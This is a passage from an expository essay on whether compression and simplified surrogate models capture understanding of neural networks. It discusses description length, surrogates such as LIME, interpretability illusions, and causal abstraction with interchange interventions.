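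The last case is about logic, and it goes back to the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Logicians usually work with several connectives, such as "and", "or", "not" and "if". In 1913 Henry Sheffer showed that one is enough. The Sheffer stroke, $A \uparrow B$, means "not both $A$ and $B$", and everything else follows from it. "Not $A$" is $A \uparrow A$, and "$A$ or $B$" becomes

$$(A \uparrow A) \uparrow (B \uparrow B)$$

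Jean Nicod then found a single axiom, written with the stroke, that replaces the usual set. The resulting system has a very small vocabulary but is miserable to use. Written out in strokes, "$A$ if and only if $B$" contains twelve letters instead of two. Wilkenfeld remembers a fellow student who memorised a whole proof about a stroke-only system for an exam and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step.

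Wilkenfeld replies to cases like these that the account concerns compression that a *person* can use. A computer might store a proof by exploiting runs of similar symbols, but people don't remember proofs that way, and most people would just have to memorise a stroke-only system. The reply is reasonable, but it concedes a lot, because bits alone can't measure understanding if a compression counts only when people can use it.

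### Which structure does the compression exploit?

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that understanding leads to compression but is not the same thing. They hold that understanding a domain means having a mental model that preserves how its parts depend on one another. Such a model makes events less surprising, and people needn't store separately what they can predict, so a shorter description is a by-product. They call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. *Compressing Graphs*, a paper in the journal Erkenntnis, also links the two by proposing that the content of understanding has the form of a compressible graph.

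People can compress the same data by exploiting very different structures, so Queloz and Beckmann think we should ask which structure a given compression exploits. Kepler exploited regularities in the motion of the planets, while the stenographer exploited regularities in Brahe's notation. Even ZIP exploits real patterns, such as repetition and frequency, and researchers have turned an ordinary file compressor into a crude generator of new data. Its output is noisy because those patterns are shallow.

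They treat the Sheffer stroke as a poor way to compress ordinary reasoning. It makes $L(M)$ smaller by cutting the vocabulary to one symbol, but makes $L(D \mid M)$ larger because every ordinary piece of reasoning gets longer. For someone who studies logic itself, though, it is a real discovery that one connective is enough. The distinction between these two purposes seems right, but the bit-counting is less convincing. A logician could define "or" once, using a few symbols, and then use the abbreviation, which would remove nearly all the extra length. The abbreviation also restores the ordinary vocabulary, which people wanted because it is easier to think with.

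That fits the most original part of their paper, which explains why people want understanding to be so compact. People constantly have to decide whom to trust and whom to learn from. Checking somebody's track record is slow, and a good record may not survive an unfamiliar case, so they ask for an explanation instead. This favours knowledge that a person can hold in memory, show in a short conversation and teach. Queloz and Beckmann express the trade-off as minimising

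$$L(D_{\text{future}} \mid M) + \lambda\, L(M)$$

where a larger $\lambda$ puts more weight on simplicity. Nobody has the future data, so in practice people fit past data and hope that simplicity will keep them from mistaking accidents for rules. They sort the possible results by how simple the model is and how well it predicts:

| | Weak predictions | Strong predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple model** | Schematic understanding: a historian's account of why a war broke out | Elegant understanding: Newton's laws |
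| **Complicated model** | Nascent understanding: Brahe's records | Opaque understanding: today's neural networks, large climate simulations |

They expect opaque understanding when accuracy is the main pressure and nothing has to be explained to anyone. The system then predicts very well, but its model is too complicated for anyone to read or pass on. They derive this from their framework, not from experiments, but it fits large networks well.

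One objection is that some understanding can't be put into principles. A chess grandmaster, for example, may see that a position is bad without being able to say why. Queloz and Beckmann reply that mental models can be tacit, and that the grandmaster must have compressed past games, since the skill carries over to new positions. The reply is plausible, but they define understanding as having a model that facilitates prediction and compression, which rules out any example of understanding without compression. They therefore disagree with Wilkenfeld less than it seems, since both sides think understanding involves compression and differ over whether it involves anything more.

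If anyone has the opaque understanding in the table, it is the network, not the people who use it. A researcher who trained a second network to predict the first would have another opaque model and would understand the first no better. An account of how a network works has to exploit structure in the network, unlike the one-line rule for addition modulo 113, which exploits the structure of arithmetic.

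### Looking up one part

The forum post gives a different reason why a ZIP file of a network's weights doesn't amount to understanding. People who understand something can answer a question about one part of it without going through everything they know. To read one weight from the middle of an ordinary ZIP file, a computer has to unpack much of what comes before it. The post suggests that a useful explanation should be "locally decodable", meaning that someone can look up one part without unpacking the whole.

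The term comes from coding theory, where a locally decodable code lets a reader recover any one bit of a message by looking at only a few bits of the encoded version. The post points out that if the reader may look at only two bits, the code's length has to grow exponentially with the length of the message. The post takes this as a hint that there are fundamental limits on making an explanation both short and easy to consult.

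That result doesn't apply here, though, because locally decodable codes are error-correcting codes. They add redundancy so that the reader gets the right bit even if part of the message is damaged, and an explanation of a network doesn't have to survive damage. Without that requirement, the conflict between compression and easy lookup mostly goes away in the cases that researchers have worked out. *Local Decoding in Distributed Compression* (2022) notes that computer scientists have adapted Lempel-Ziv algorithms, the family that includes ZIP, to allow efficient lookups. The simplest way is to compress the data in separate blocks, although this misses any regularity that runs across them.

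Sharper results exist for long strings of independent random bits. If one bit in ten is a 1, no method can reliably compress the string to less than about 47 percent of its length, which is the $H(p)$ from Dennett's dots. Chandar, Tchamkerten and Vatedka (2025), in *Compression with Privacy-Preserving Random Access*, describe earlier schemes that come as close to this limit as one likes while letting a reader recover any bit from a fixed number of compressed bits, however long the string. They prove that each lookup can also be made to reveal nothing about the other bits. Independent bits are about the simplest data there is, whereas the weights of a trained network depend on one another in ways nobody has mapped. These results therefore remove one reason to doubt that short, searchable explanations of networks can exist, but they don't show that such explanations do exist.

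A commenter on the post asks why the parts should be parts of the original file, which seems a more serious problem. People want to look up things like how the network handles negation, which may not be stored in any one stretch of the file. Hardly anyone wants to look up a single weight. An explanation could have its own parts, clearly connected to each other, that don't correspond to the stored numbers at all.

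Lookups also take *time*, which Kolmogorov complexity ignores. Another commenter notes that a differential equation may fit on one line, but somebody has to calculate the paths it describes step by step. A training script is a starker example. The data for addition modulo 113 takes one line to generate, so a short script with fixed random starting values exactly describes every weight in a network trained on that data. Unlike the rule for addition, the script describes the network itself. But whoever wrote it, before the network existed, could not have learned about the network's sines and cosines by reading it. They would have had to train the network and then investigate it.

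### Description length as a research tool

Interpretability researchers have used description length mainly to choose between ways of taking a network apart. For example, anyone who trains a sparse autoencoder has to decide how many features it should have. If the only goal is to have fewer features active at once, the best solution is a separate feature for every activation in the data, with exactly one active each time, which merely memorises the data.

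Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, proposed choosing the shortest description instead. Imagine sending the activations to a friend who already has the list of features. If $k$ of the $N$ features are active and the strength of each takes $B$ bits, each token costs at most about

$$k\,(B + \log_2 N)$$

bits, because the sender has to specify which features are active as well as how strongly. One autoencoder for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, has 25,000 features with 65 active at a time. At 7 bits per strength, that makes 1,405 bits per token, against 5,376 for sending the 768 raw activations. The paper puts the memorising list at 13,993 bits, but that figure multiplies $B$ by $\log_2 N$ where the formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006, so the autoencoder still wins, though by much less.

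The comparison isn't quite fair, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder loses some information and the alternatives don't. It also leaves out the length of the list itself, the $L(M)$ of the two-part code. At 7 bits per number, the 25,000 features take about 134 million bits to describe, and the savings over raw activations exceed that after about 34,000 tokens. A list long enough to cover every possible text of 128 tokens would always take more bits than it saved, which is a better reason to reject it than the number of bits per token.

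They tried the method on images of handwritten digits, comparing autoencoders that were equally accurate. When many features were active at once, they looked like small fragments of digits. When very few were active, they looked like whole digits copied from the data. The autoencoder that gave the shortest description fell between these extremes, and its features looked like pen strokes, which is how a person might describe a digit. This is encouraging, but it is only one simple dataset, and the researchers themselves judged that the strokes were meaningful.

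Description length also gives a rule for when to split features. Suppose that features $A$ and $B$ are each present 10 percent of the time, independently. An autoencoder could use two features, $A$ and $B$, or three, "only $A$", "only $B$" and "both". Using three always lowers the average number of active features, here from 0.20 to 0.19, so a preference for sparsity favours the split. But it raises the description length from 0.938 bits to 0.954. If $A$ and $B$ nearly always occurred together, splitting would save bits and so be worthwhile.

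Ayonrinde and colleagues relied on compression, but they also required that people be able to understand each feature separately, so that an explanation of several features is just the separate explanations put together. Otherwise, a person might have to consider how each feature interacts with every other, and 25,000 features make more than 300 million pairs.

In May 2026, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, turned this extra requirement into a cost of its own. Their compositional description length is the sum

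$$L^{\text{rep}} + L^{\text{int}}$$

The structural cost, $L^{\text{rep}}$, is the number of bits needed to describe each component and how the components connect. It depends only on how the network is divided up, so a computer can calculate it. The interpretation cost, $L^{\text{int}}$, is the cost of connecting those components to concepts that a particular interpreter has, so it varies from person to person.

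Their worked example is a small network that takes 64 input numbers and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection. Describing the network as one block takes 2,096 bits. Describing it as a shared component feeding an animal part and a colour part takes 1,824. The colour part doesn't need the shared component, and removing that connection shortens the description to 1,744 bits. This final description also shows that the network handles colour separately.

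Here the shorter description is also easier to read, but that won't always happen. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose a "parsimony criterion": a new way of dividing the network improves the explanation only if it saves at least as many structural bits as it adds in interpretation. Removing the connection saved 80 bits, so it would have failed the criterion if the result had been more than 80 bits harder to interpret. The stroke-only version of logic would presumably fail for most people, though it might pass for a logician.

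They also show that structural compression is guaranteed to help if the code gives shorter descriptions to the kinds of structure that people find easier to interpret. This is true but close to circular, since somebody has to know which kinds those are before choosing the code. Their hope rests on the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable system, because the regularities a network exploits will often be ones that people use too. None of their formal results depends on this conjecture. They don't give a way to measure how much effort an explanation takes to interpret, and they note that most progress so far has been on the structural side, which is easier to optimise. For a large network, nobody can yet say whether saving a million structural bits makes the explanation better or worse for the reader.

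## Simplified models that copy behaviour, and how they can mislead

The easiest way to get a short account of a network is to build a simple model, called a surrogate, that copies its behaviour without examining its internal workings. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record its answers, and fit the surrogate to them. The surrogate can be a weighted sum, a short list of if-then rules, or a decision tree, which is a flowchart of questions about the input. Researchers fit it to the network's answers rather than the correct ones because the aim is to reproduce the network, including its mistakes. They then measure how well the surrogate agrees with the network, preferably on inputs that weren't used to fit it.

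For yes-or-no decisions, the measure is usually the share of inputs on which the two agree. For numerical outputs it is often $R^2$. If $f$ is the network and $g$ the surrogate,

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

An $R^2$ of 1 means the surrogate's outputs always match the network's, while 0 means the surrogate does no better than always predicting the network's average output.

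A global surrogate covers all of the network's inputs, while a local one covers a single input and its surroundings. LIME, the method that explained the refused loan, is the best-known local one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it to describe the input in terms that people can follow, such as which words a text contains, even if the network uses something more complicated. With a text, LIME makes its altered copies $z$ by deleting words at random, and the weighted sum $g$ that it fits is the one that minimises

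$$\sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z)\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g), \qquad \pi_x(z) = e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

$D$ is the distance between the copy and the original input $x$, so close copies count for more. $\Omega$ penalises complexity, in practice by limiting $g$ to a fixed maximum number of words. Someone also has to choose $\sigma$, which sets the size of the neighbourhood.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of this method. If a network labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches will explain why, since the colour is everywhere. If the network's output is highly non-linear even for inputs close to the one being explained, no weighted sum will fit it well. They suggest telling the user how good the fit is.

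### "Explanations must be wrong"

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that nobody should rely on surrogates for decisions such as bail and parole. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes, because if a surrogate agreed with the network on every input, people could use the surrogate instead. Any surrogate for a network that people still need must therefore disagree with it on some inputs. A surrogate with 90 percent agreement is wrong about one in ten of the network's decisions, and Rudin thinks this is enough to undermine trust in both the surrogate and the network.

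The "must" is a little too strong. The phrase "the distance between $a$ and $b$" correctly describes the six-weight network's output on every input, and it is much shorter than the network. Rudin allows for such cases by saying the original network was interpretable all along. That seems fair, although someone might still want to know how the network gets its answers.

Anyone who can run both the network and the surrogate on a loan application can see whether it falls in the 10 percent where they disagree, and discard the explanation if it does. A list of known exceptions would also help, but it would make the explanation longer. Running both models doesn't show where they will disagree on future applications, or whether the surrogate gives the right reason when they agree.

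Rudin considers it a more important problem that a surrogate can match a model's outputs while using different inputs. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again after release. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to COMPAS scores, included race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a surrogate could use race as a stand-in for them and reproduce the scores fairly well even if COMPAS never used race. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations.

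It may still be true, and important, that black defendants get higher scores. A surrogate can support that claim about outputs, but not the claim "you got this score because you are black", which is about how the score was calculated. Rudin proposes calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" so that people don't confuse the two. She would prefer to use a simple model in the first place, and cites a list of three rules that uses only age and the number of past crimes but is as accurate as COMPAS, which has 130 or more factors. This is a strong argument for tables of data with meaningful columns, but no one has a comparably simple model that could replace a chatbot.

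### The same answers by different steps

Ayonrinde and Jaburi name two properties that were conflated in the COMPAS dispute. An explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it produces the same outputs as the network. It has explanatory faithfulness if its steps also match the network's internal steps. To define the second property precisely, they assume that the explanation is detailed enough to run, so that it produces its own intermediate values. Let $s_i$ be those values at layer $i$, and $x_i$ the network's activations there. The explanation is explanatorily faithful over a given range of inputs to the extent that $s_i$ closely matches $x_i$ at every layer.

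The distance network shows why the second condition is needed. One way to find the distance between two numbers is to subtract one from the other and drop any minus sign. Another is to identify the larger number and subtract the smaller from it. The two procedures agree on every possible pair, so we can't determine which one the network uses by testing its outputs, but we can rule one out by looking at its activations. The first layer produces 2 and 0 both for 5 and 3 and for 105 and 103. The network has therefore lost the larger number by that point, so the second procedure doesn't describe how it works.

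The first procedure does better, but it doesn't match the activations exactly either. Its intermediate value is $a - b$, which is negative when $b$ is larger, and neither neuron ever has a negative activation. The value is still there, though, since

$$h_1 - h_2 = \max(0,\,a-b) - \max(0,\,b-a) = a - b$$

Read literally, the layer-by-layer criterion would count against the first procedure because it has one number where the network has two. It would also count against any high-level model, which by definition has fewer variables than the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that "the stages of the explanation should match the model layers". This would count against explaining clock arithmetic as adding angles if a network spread the addition over two layers.

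That seems too strict. An account can leave out a layer without being wrong about it, and the number of layers a step takes may be an accident of the network's design. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use a looser wording elsewhere, asking that the causal structure of the explanation be faithful to that of the network at each stage. A simplified account could meet this requirement if each of its intermediate values corresponded to something in the network, and changing that thing had the effect the account predicts. The translation between the two (here, subtracting one neuron from the other) would have to be too simple to do the computing itself. Causal abstraction is a precise version of this requirement.

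"Find the larger number" still fails the looser criterion. So does a LIME explanation, because a weighted sum of inputs has no intermediate steps to compare.

### How much a small residual can hold

Even people who care only about outputs can be misled by a surrogate's close agreement with a network. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a small network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear surrogate to the network's predictions and a second linear model directly to the costs. The surrogate matched the network closely, with an $R^2$ of 0.92. Against the true costs, the network had an $R^2$ of 0.87, the second linear model 0.78, and the surrogate only 0.67.

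This doesn't make the surrogate unfaithful, since it was built to copy the network, not to predict costs. But it may not explain why the network predicts better than a simple formula. The network's advantage over the plain linear model is 0.09, and the surrogate leaves out 0.08 of the variation in the network's output, which could include nearly all of what produces that advantage. No linear surrogate could be expected to keep the advantage, because the plain linear model is already the best linear fit to the data. Vaintrob's table of word frequencies has the same problem with Llama.

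It is harder to see why the surrogate did so much worse than the plain linear model. If both were the best linear fits to the same data, a gap of 0.11 would mean that adding a weighted sum of the inputs to the network's output could raise its score from 0.87 to 0.98. Training would normally achieve such an easy gain. Some of the gap probably comes from how the models were fitted or from differences between the training and test data, so comparing the surrogate with the network is safer than comparing it with the linear model.

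Eshbaugh's other experiment used house prices in California. The network learned from homes in the middle 80 percent of the income range, and Eshbaugh then tried it on the top and bottom tenths. In the bottom tenth, the surrogate's agreement with the network fell from about 0.65 to 0.29. In the top tenth it stayed at about 0.65, but the network itself got much worse at predicting prices, and the surrogate, which had been clearly less accurate than the network in the middle range, was now slightly more accurate. Somebody who watched only the agreement score would not have noticed that anything had changed. (An agreement of 0.65 isn't very close to begin with, so this is weaker evidence than the insurance result.)

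### Agreement that breaks on new kinds of input

The trouble with these surrogates may be that they are built from outputs alone. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) instead simplified components inside working networks, one at a time, and checked whether the simplified version still behaved like the original.

Their main task was matching brackets. After "( [ ] {", for example, the next closing bracket has to be "}". They trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on 200,000 strings with 20 kinds of bracket nested at most ten deep. The networks seemed to learn a sensible method, in which the first layer computes how deeply nested each position is and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

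Friedman and colleagues then simplified the numbers that determine which earlier positions the second layer draws on. They kept only the few directions in which these numbers varied most over a sample of training strings, which is a common way to make activations easier to read. With four directions, the simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the full one on familiar arrangements of brackets. On new arrangements, the full network was still almost always right, but the simplified one often made different predictions.

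This appears to happen because the directions with the most variation carry coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is enough for easy strings, but the finer information the network needs for harder ones accounts for little of the variation, so the simplification discards it first. Fitting the simplification to more varied strings might help, but only partly, because even a very important feature can vary little.

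Another simplification erred in the opposite direction. Friedman and colleagues took a network that spreads its attention over several earlier positions and made it attend only to the highest-scoring one. The simplified version matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training. On those, the original was right about 75 percent of the time and the simplified version did slightly better, so anyone who used it to predict the original's failures would have been too optimistic. Because simplifications can err in either direction, there is no standard correction for them.

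Larger networks that completed Java code gave similar results. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go, most of all when the network had to copy a name from earlier in the program. Simplifying one attention head cut agreement on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the unfamiliar languages. Agreement was not visibly lower on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues about which bracket comes next. All of these networks were small by today's standards. Friedman and colleagues suspect that simplifying a whole circuit at once would widen the gaps between familiar and unfamiliar code.

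Neuroscientists had the same problem when they studied the retina by showing it simple bars and grids. Some retinal cells respond only when an object moves differently from its background, and experiments with bars would never have revealed this.

### Did the network learn Newton's laws?

Agreement on many new cases does not always settle what a network is doing. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe an example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next positions from their earlier ones. On solar systems it had never encountered, its predictions had an $R^2$ above 0.9999.

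The simulations followed Newton's laws, so those laws are an extremely short and almost perfectly accurate surrogate for the network. It would be natural to conclude that the network works out gravitational forces. But there are at least two ways to predict an orbit. The Newtonian way uses only the last two positions:

$$\vec r_{t+1} \approx 2\vec r_t - \vec r_{t-1} - \frac{GM\,\vec r_t}{\lVert \vec r_t\rVert^3}\,\Delta t^2$$

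The planet continues as it was going and bends a little towards the sun. The other way, which is closer to Kepler's, is to fit an ellipse to all the earlier positions and continue along it, without using forces.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it a small amount of further training on a related task and looked at how it filled in the rest. The idea is that a network that already represents the relevant physics should need only a few examples. They asked for the force on each planet, supplied 1 percent of the true answers, and got poor results. They then repeated the exercise with 10,000 solar systems and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law of gravity implied by the network's answers. The true law is

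$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws, all of them nonsense. One was $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on distance. When a learning program was given the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it relied on piecemeal rules that work for one task but fail on the next. They found something similar with the board game Othello. Networks that had learned to continue games with legal moves often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the incorrect board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. The networks seemed to keep as much of the board as they needed to produce legal moves. This evidence is all somewhat indirect because it shows what a network picks up easily after further training,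 rather than how it made its original predictions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked inside similar networks. They attribute part of the failure to how the earlier network received its data. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, with nothing to indicate which were neighbours, and the network never fully learned their layout. They instead used ordinary coordinates and a simpler set of orbits, and varied how many past positions the network could use. When it could use 100, they could read the dimensions of the ellipse from its activations almost perfectly ($R^2$ of about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). When it could use only two, they could read the forces almost perfectly (about 0.999) and the ellipse less well.

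Networks with nearly the same design, trained on the same orbits, can represent different quantities. However, being able to read a quantity from a network's activations doesn't prove that the network uses it, and 0.9 isn't a low score. Still, the Keplerian network was the better predictor over long stretches, so anyone who took accuracy as a sign of Newtonian physics would have picked the wrong network.

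Whether the difference matters depends on how the account will be used. Either account is good enough to predict where the network will put a planet next month, but they lead to different predictions about a planet with two suns. Liu and colleagues speculate that only the Newtonian kind of network would cope with situations far outside its training. The difference also matters to anyone who wants to edit the network by changing the forces it computes, because that works only if it computes forces. More testing can reduce the uncertainty about new inputs, but it can't always reveal the steps the network uses, as the two ways of finding a distance show.

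### What a local explanation rules out

Local surrogates avoid some of these problems by claiming less, but they may claim so little that the user learns nothing. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, made this worry exact for tables of data, such as loan applications. Suppose the user knows only that the decision function belongs to some class $\mathcal{F}$, and sees its output for one application, $x_0$. Let $\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}$ be all the functions in the class that give that output, and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}$ the ones that also give the same explanation. The explanation is informative if it narrows down what the function could do on some other applications. Formally, for a large enough random sample $S$ of inputs,

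$$\Pr_S\left(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S \subsetneq \mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\right) > 0$$

where $|_S$ means that only the outputs on $S$ count.

If the function is a straight line, an explanation that reports its slope at $x_0$ is very informative, because the slope and one output determine the whole function. But if the line can have wiggles too small to matter, the slope at $x_0$ could be almost anything regardless of the line's overall shape, so reporting it rules out nothing about the rest of the function.

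Günther and colleagues prove that slopes are also uninformative for differentiable functions in general, but become informative if there is a known limit on how fast they can change. They treat LIME as a variant of slope-based explanation. SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the inputs, is uninformative about decision trees unless their depth has a known limit. Collecting any finite number of explanations doesn't help. Even a user told "you would have got the loan with 2,000 more in income" can't be certain about the result at any other income without knowing that the function is simple or that 2,000 is the smallest change that would work. In the second case, the user learns that 1,000 more would not have been enough, but nothing about 3,000 more. The search methods people use in practice don't guarantee finding the smallest change.

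This is a demanding standard, because it counts only what the user can rule out with certainty. By the same standard, testing the network itself on a million inputs would provide no information about the next one, since a rich enough class contains functions that match all million results but differ arbitrarily on other inputs. People usually assume that a network won't behave so erratically, and they are often right. Günther and colleagues leave arguments from probability to future work and accept that uninformative explanations can still be useful for exploring data or finding bugs. Their theorems show that a local explanation needs to come with a limit on how erratic the network can be, and that this limit has to come from elsewhere.

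### What a surrogate can answer

The best argument for surrogates is that many questions are only about a network's outputs over a range of inputs that somebody has tested. A bank may want to know roughly how its network's decisions vary with age and income among the people who usually apply. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 95 percent of a representative sample gives a good answer, with a known margin of error, even if the two compute their decisions differently.

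Surrogates can also suggest where to look for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a program that sorted online posts into ones about Christianity and ones about atheism. The program was right 94 percent of the time on posts held back from training, but LIME's explanation for one post relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training examples, and 99 percent of those were about atheism. The program had learned a quirk of the dataset that would be useless elsewhere. In this use the surrogate only has to produce a good guess, because a developer can test it by deleting "Posting" from a few messages and running the program again.

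Some simplified models come with a proof that some conclusions drawn from them also hold for the original network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) look for small sets of inputs that are sufficient for a decision, meaning that the decision stays the same however the other inputs vary within a given distance. In their toy example, fixing two of three inputs and letting the third range from 0 to 1 keeps one class's score between 15 and 22 and the other's between 46 and 55. The second class always scores higher, so the two fixed inputs are sufficient. Checking this for a large network is very slow, so they merge neurons that behave alike and track the largest error this could cause. The reduced network then gives a range for each score instead of a single number. If a set of inputs is sufficient for the reduced network, it is provably sufficient for the original.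 If it isn't, it may still be sufficient for the original, so the method repeats the check with a slightly larger network. Sampling-based methods usually produced sets that were not sufficient.

The proof covers one decision and its neighbourhood, and it doesn't describe the steps the network takes. It also depends on error limits calculated from the network's weights, which a surrogate fitted only to outputs could not supply. A computer therefore has to go through the neurons to produce the guarantee, although the person relying on it doesn't.

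## When a simple model truly describes the network's computation

To check whether a simplified account has the network's steps right, researchers have to change something inside the network and see whether the output changes as the account predicts. Causal abstraction, the theory behind these experiments, is the main attempt so far to define when a high-level model correctly describes a network's internal computation. Researchers can use it to test an account's faithfulness even if the account doesn't have one step per layer.

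### Swapping one intermediate value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and somebody suspects that it adds $a$ and $b$ first. As a high-level causal model, the hypothesis is

$$S = a + b, \qquad \text{output} = S + c$$

A causal model consists of variables and a rule for calculating each one from others. Unlike a plain formula for the output, it also determines the effect of interventions. For example, setting $S$ to 9 replaces the rule for $S$, so the output is $9 + c$ whatever $a$ and $b$ are.

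An alignment map connects these variables to the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines an alignment as a division of the network's internal variables into non-overlapping blocks, one for each high-level variable and one for leftovers. The alignment also includes a rule for translating the activations in each high-level variable's block into a value of that variable. In the example, someone has to specify which activations hold $S$.

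To test the hypothesis, we run the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6). We then run it on the base again, but replace the activations in the block for $S$ with those from the source run and compute the rest of the network as usual. This is called an interchange intervention. In the high-level model, $S$ is now 4 + 5 = 9 while $c$ is still 3, so the output should be 12. Neither ordinary run gives that answer, since the base adds up to 6 and the source to 15.

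An output of 12 is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The source exceeds the base by 3 in every position, so a block that held $b + c$ or $a + c$ would give 12 as well. A source of (4, 6, 10) separates them:

| What the block really holds | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 12 | 13 |
| $b + c$ | 12 | 17 |
| $a + c$ | 12 | 16 |
| $a$ alone | 9 | 9 |
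| The whole sum | 15 | 20 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 | 6 |

Researchers therefore try many pairs of inputs. In general, write $\mathcal{L}$ for the network, $\mathcal{H}$ for the high-level model and $\tau$ for the translation that the alignment provides. Then $\mathcal{H}$ is a causal abstraction of $\mathcal{L}$ if, for every input $x$ and every intervention $I$ on the blocks,

$$\tau\bigl(\mathcal{L}_{I}(x)\bigr) = \mathcal{H}_{\tau(I)}\bigl(\tau(x)\bigr)$$

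A high-level model truly describes a network's computation if changing the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating first and making the matching change in the high-level model. Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, and nobody can try every intervention on a large one, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the high-level model's.

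### Finding the state without labelling neurons

The hard part is finding the block. Suppose the network's only hidden layer has two neurons,

$$h_1 = 0.8S - 0.6c, \qquad h_2 = 0.6S + 0.8c$$

and the output is $0.2h_1 + 1.4h_2$, which works out to $S + c$. Neither neuron holds $S$. With the base (1, 2, 3) and source (4, 5, 6), swapping $h_1$ gives 6.6 and swapping $h_2$ gives 14.4. But the combination $0.8h_1 + 0.6h_2$ is exactly $S$, and $-0.6h_1 + 0.8h_2$ is exactly $c$. If we convert the activations to these two combinations, replace only the one for $S$, and convert back, the neurons become 5.4 and 7.8 and the output is 12. So the network does compute $S$, and somebody who tried only whole neurons would have missed it.

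*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which looks for such combinations automatically. The researcher supplies a high-level model, chooses a layer, and decides how many dimensions each variable may occupy. The algorithm starts from an arbitrary rotation of the layer's activations, makes swaps in the rotated coordinates, rotates back, and compares the network's output with the output the high-level model predicts. After each comparison, it adjusts the rotation to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed, and the researcher doesn't have to work out what any neuron does.

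Geiger and colleagues tested the alignment search on a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. So A, A, B, B and A, B, C, D are true, but A, B, C, C is false. They trained a small network with 16 neurons per layer to do this perfectly, then tested whether it first determines if each pair matches. In the first layer, the search found an alignment with an IIA of 100 percent, where chance is about 50. The best alignment with whole groups of neurons reached only 60 percent in a brute-force search, and 73 percent when they picked the neurons closest to the learned alignment. All these scores come from the data used to fit the alignments. A rival model, in which the network first stores the first object and does everything else later, stayed near chance.

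This is about as good as such results get. A few variables describe the network's computation, and the description survives interventions on the inside.

Their other experiment shows why even a score of 100 percent needs interpreting. They trained BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a perfect alignment with a variable for the relation between the two words. But a further search within the aligned part of the network split it almost perfectly into one part for each word, so the network was apparently storing the two words side by side. Swapping both words also swaps the relation between them, so the test couldn't distinguish a stored relation from two stored words that the network could use to compute the relation later.

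Intermediate scores are even harder to interpret. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 to evaluate the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each part is true half the time. They looked for a state that holds the final answer and found a candidate at one early position with an IIA of about 78 percent. Grouping inputs by which swaps worked suggested that the state tracked only $o_3$, which matches the answer on most inputs because "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is usually false. A state that held only $o_3$ would score about 81 percent. The score alone didn't show that the hypothesis was right for one kind of input but wrong across kinds. Adding "$o_1$ and $o_2$" as a separate variable fixed the hypothesis, and repeating the procedure recovered the rest of the formula.

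### Any algorithm fits, if the map is clever enough

Researchers often treat high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) as enough to show that a simple model truly describes the network's computation. For example, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) states that "high IIA means the causal hypothesis is faithfully implemented." Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise the most serious objection to this view in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*.

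Their starting point is that nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires the alignment map to be a rotation. Any reversible translation of a layer's activations will do, however complicated. They then prove that, if we allow all such translations, *every* algorithm for a task is an abstraction of *every* network that solves it, given some fairly weak assumptions:

- One could list all the possible inputs, as with finite strings of text.
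- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would produce it.
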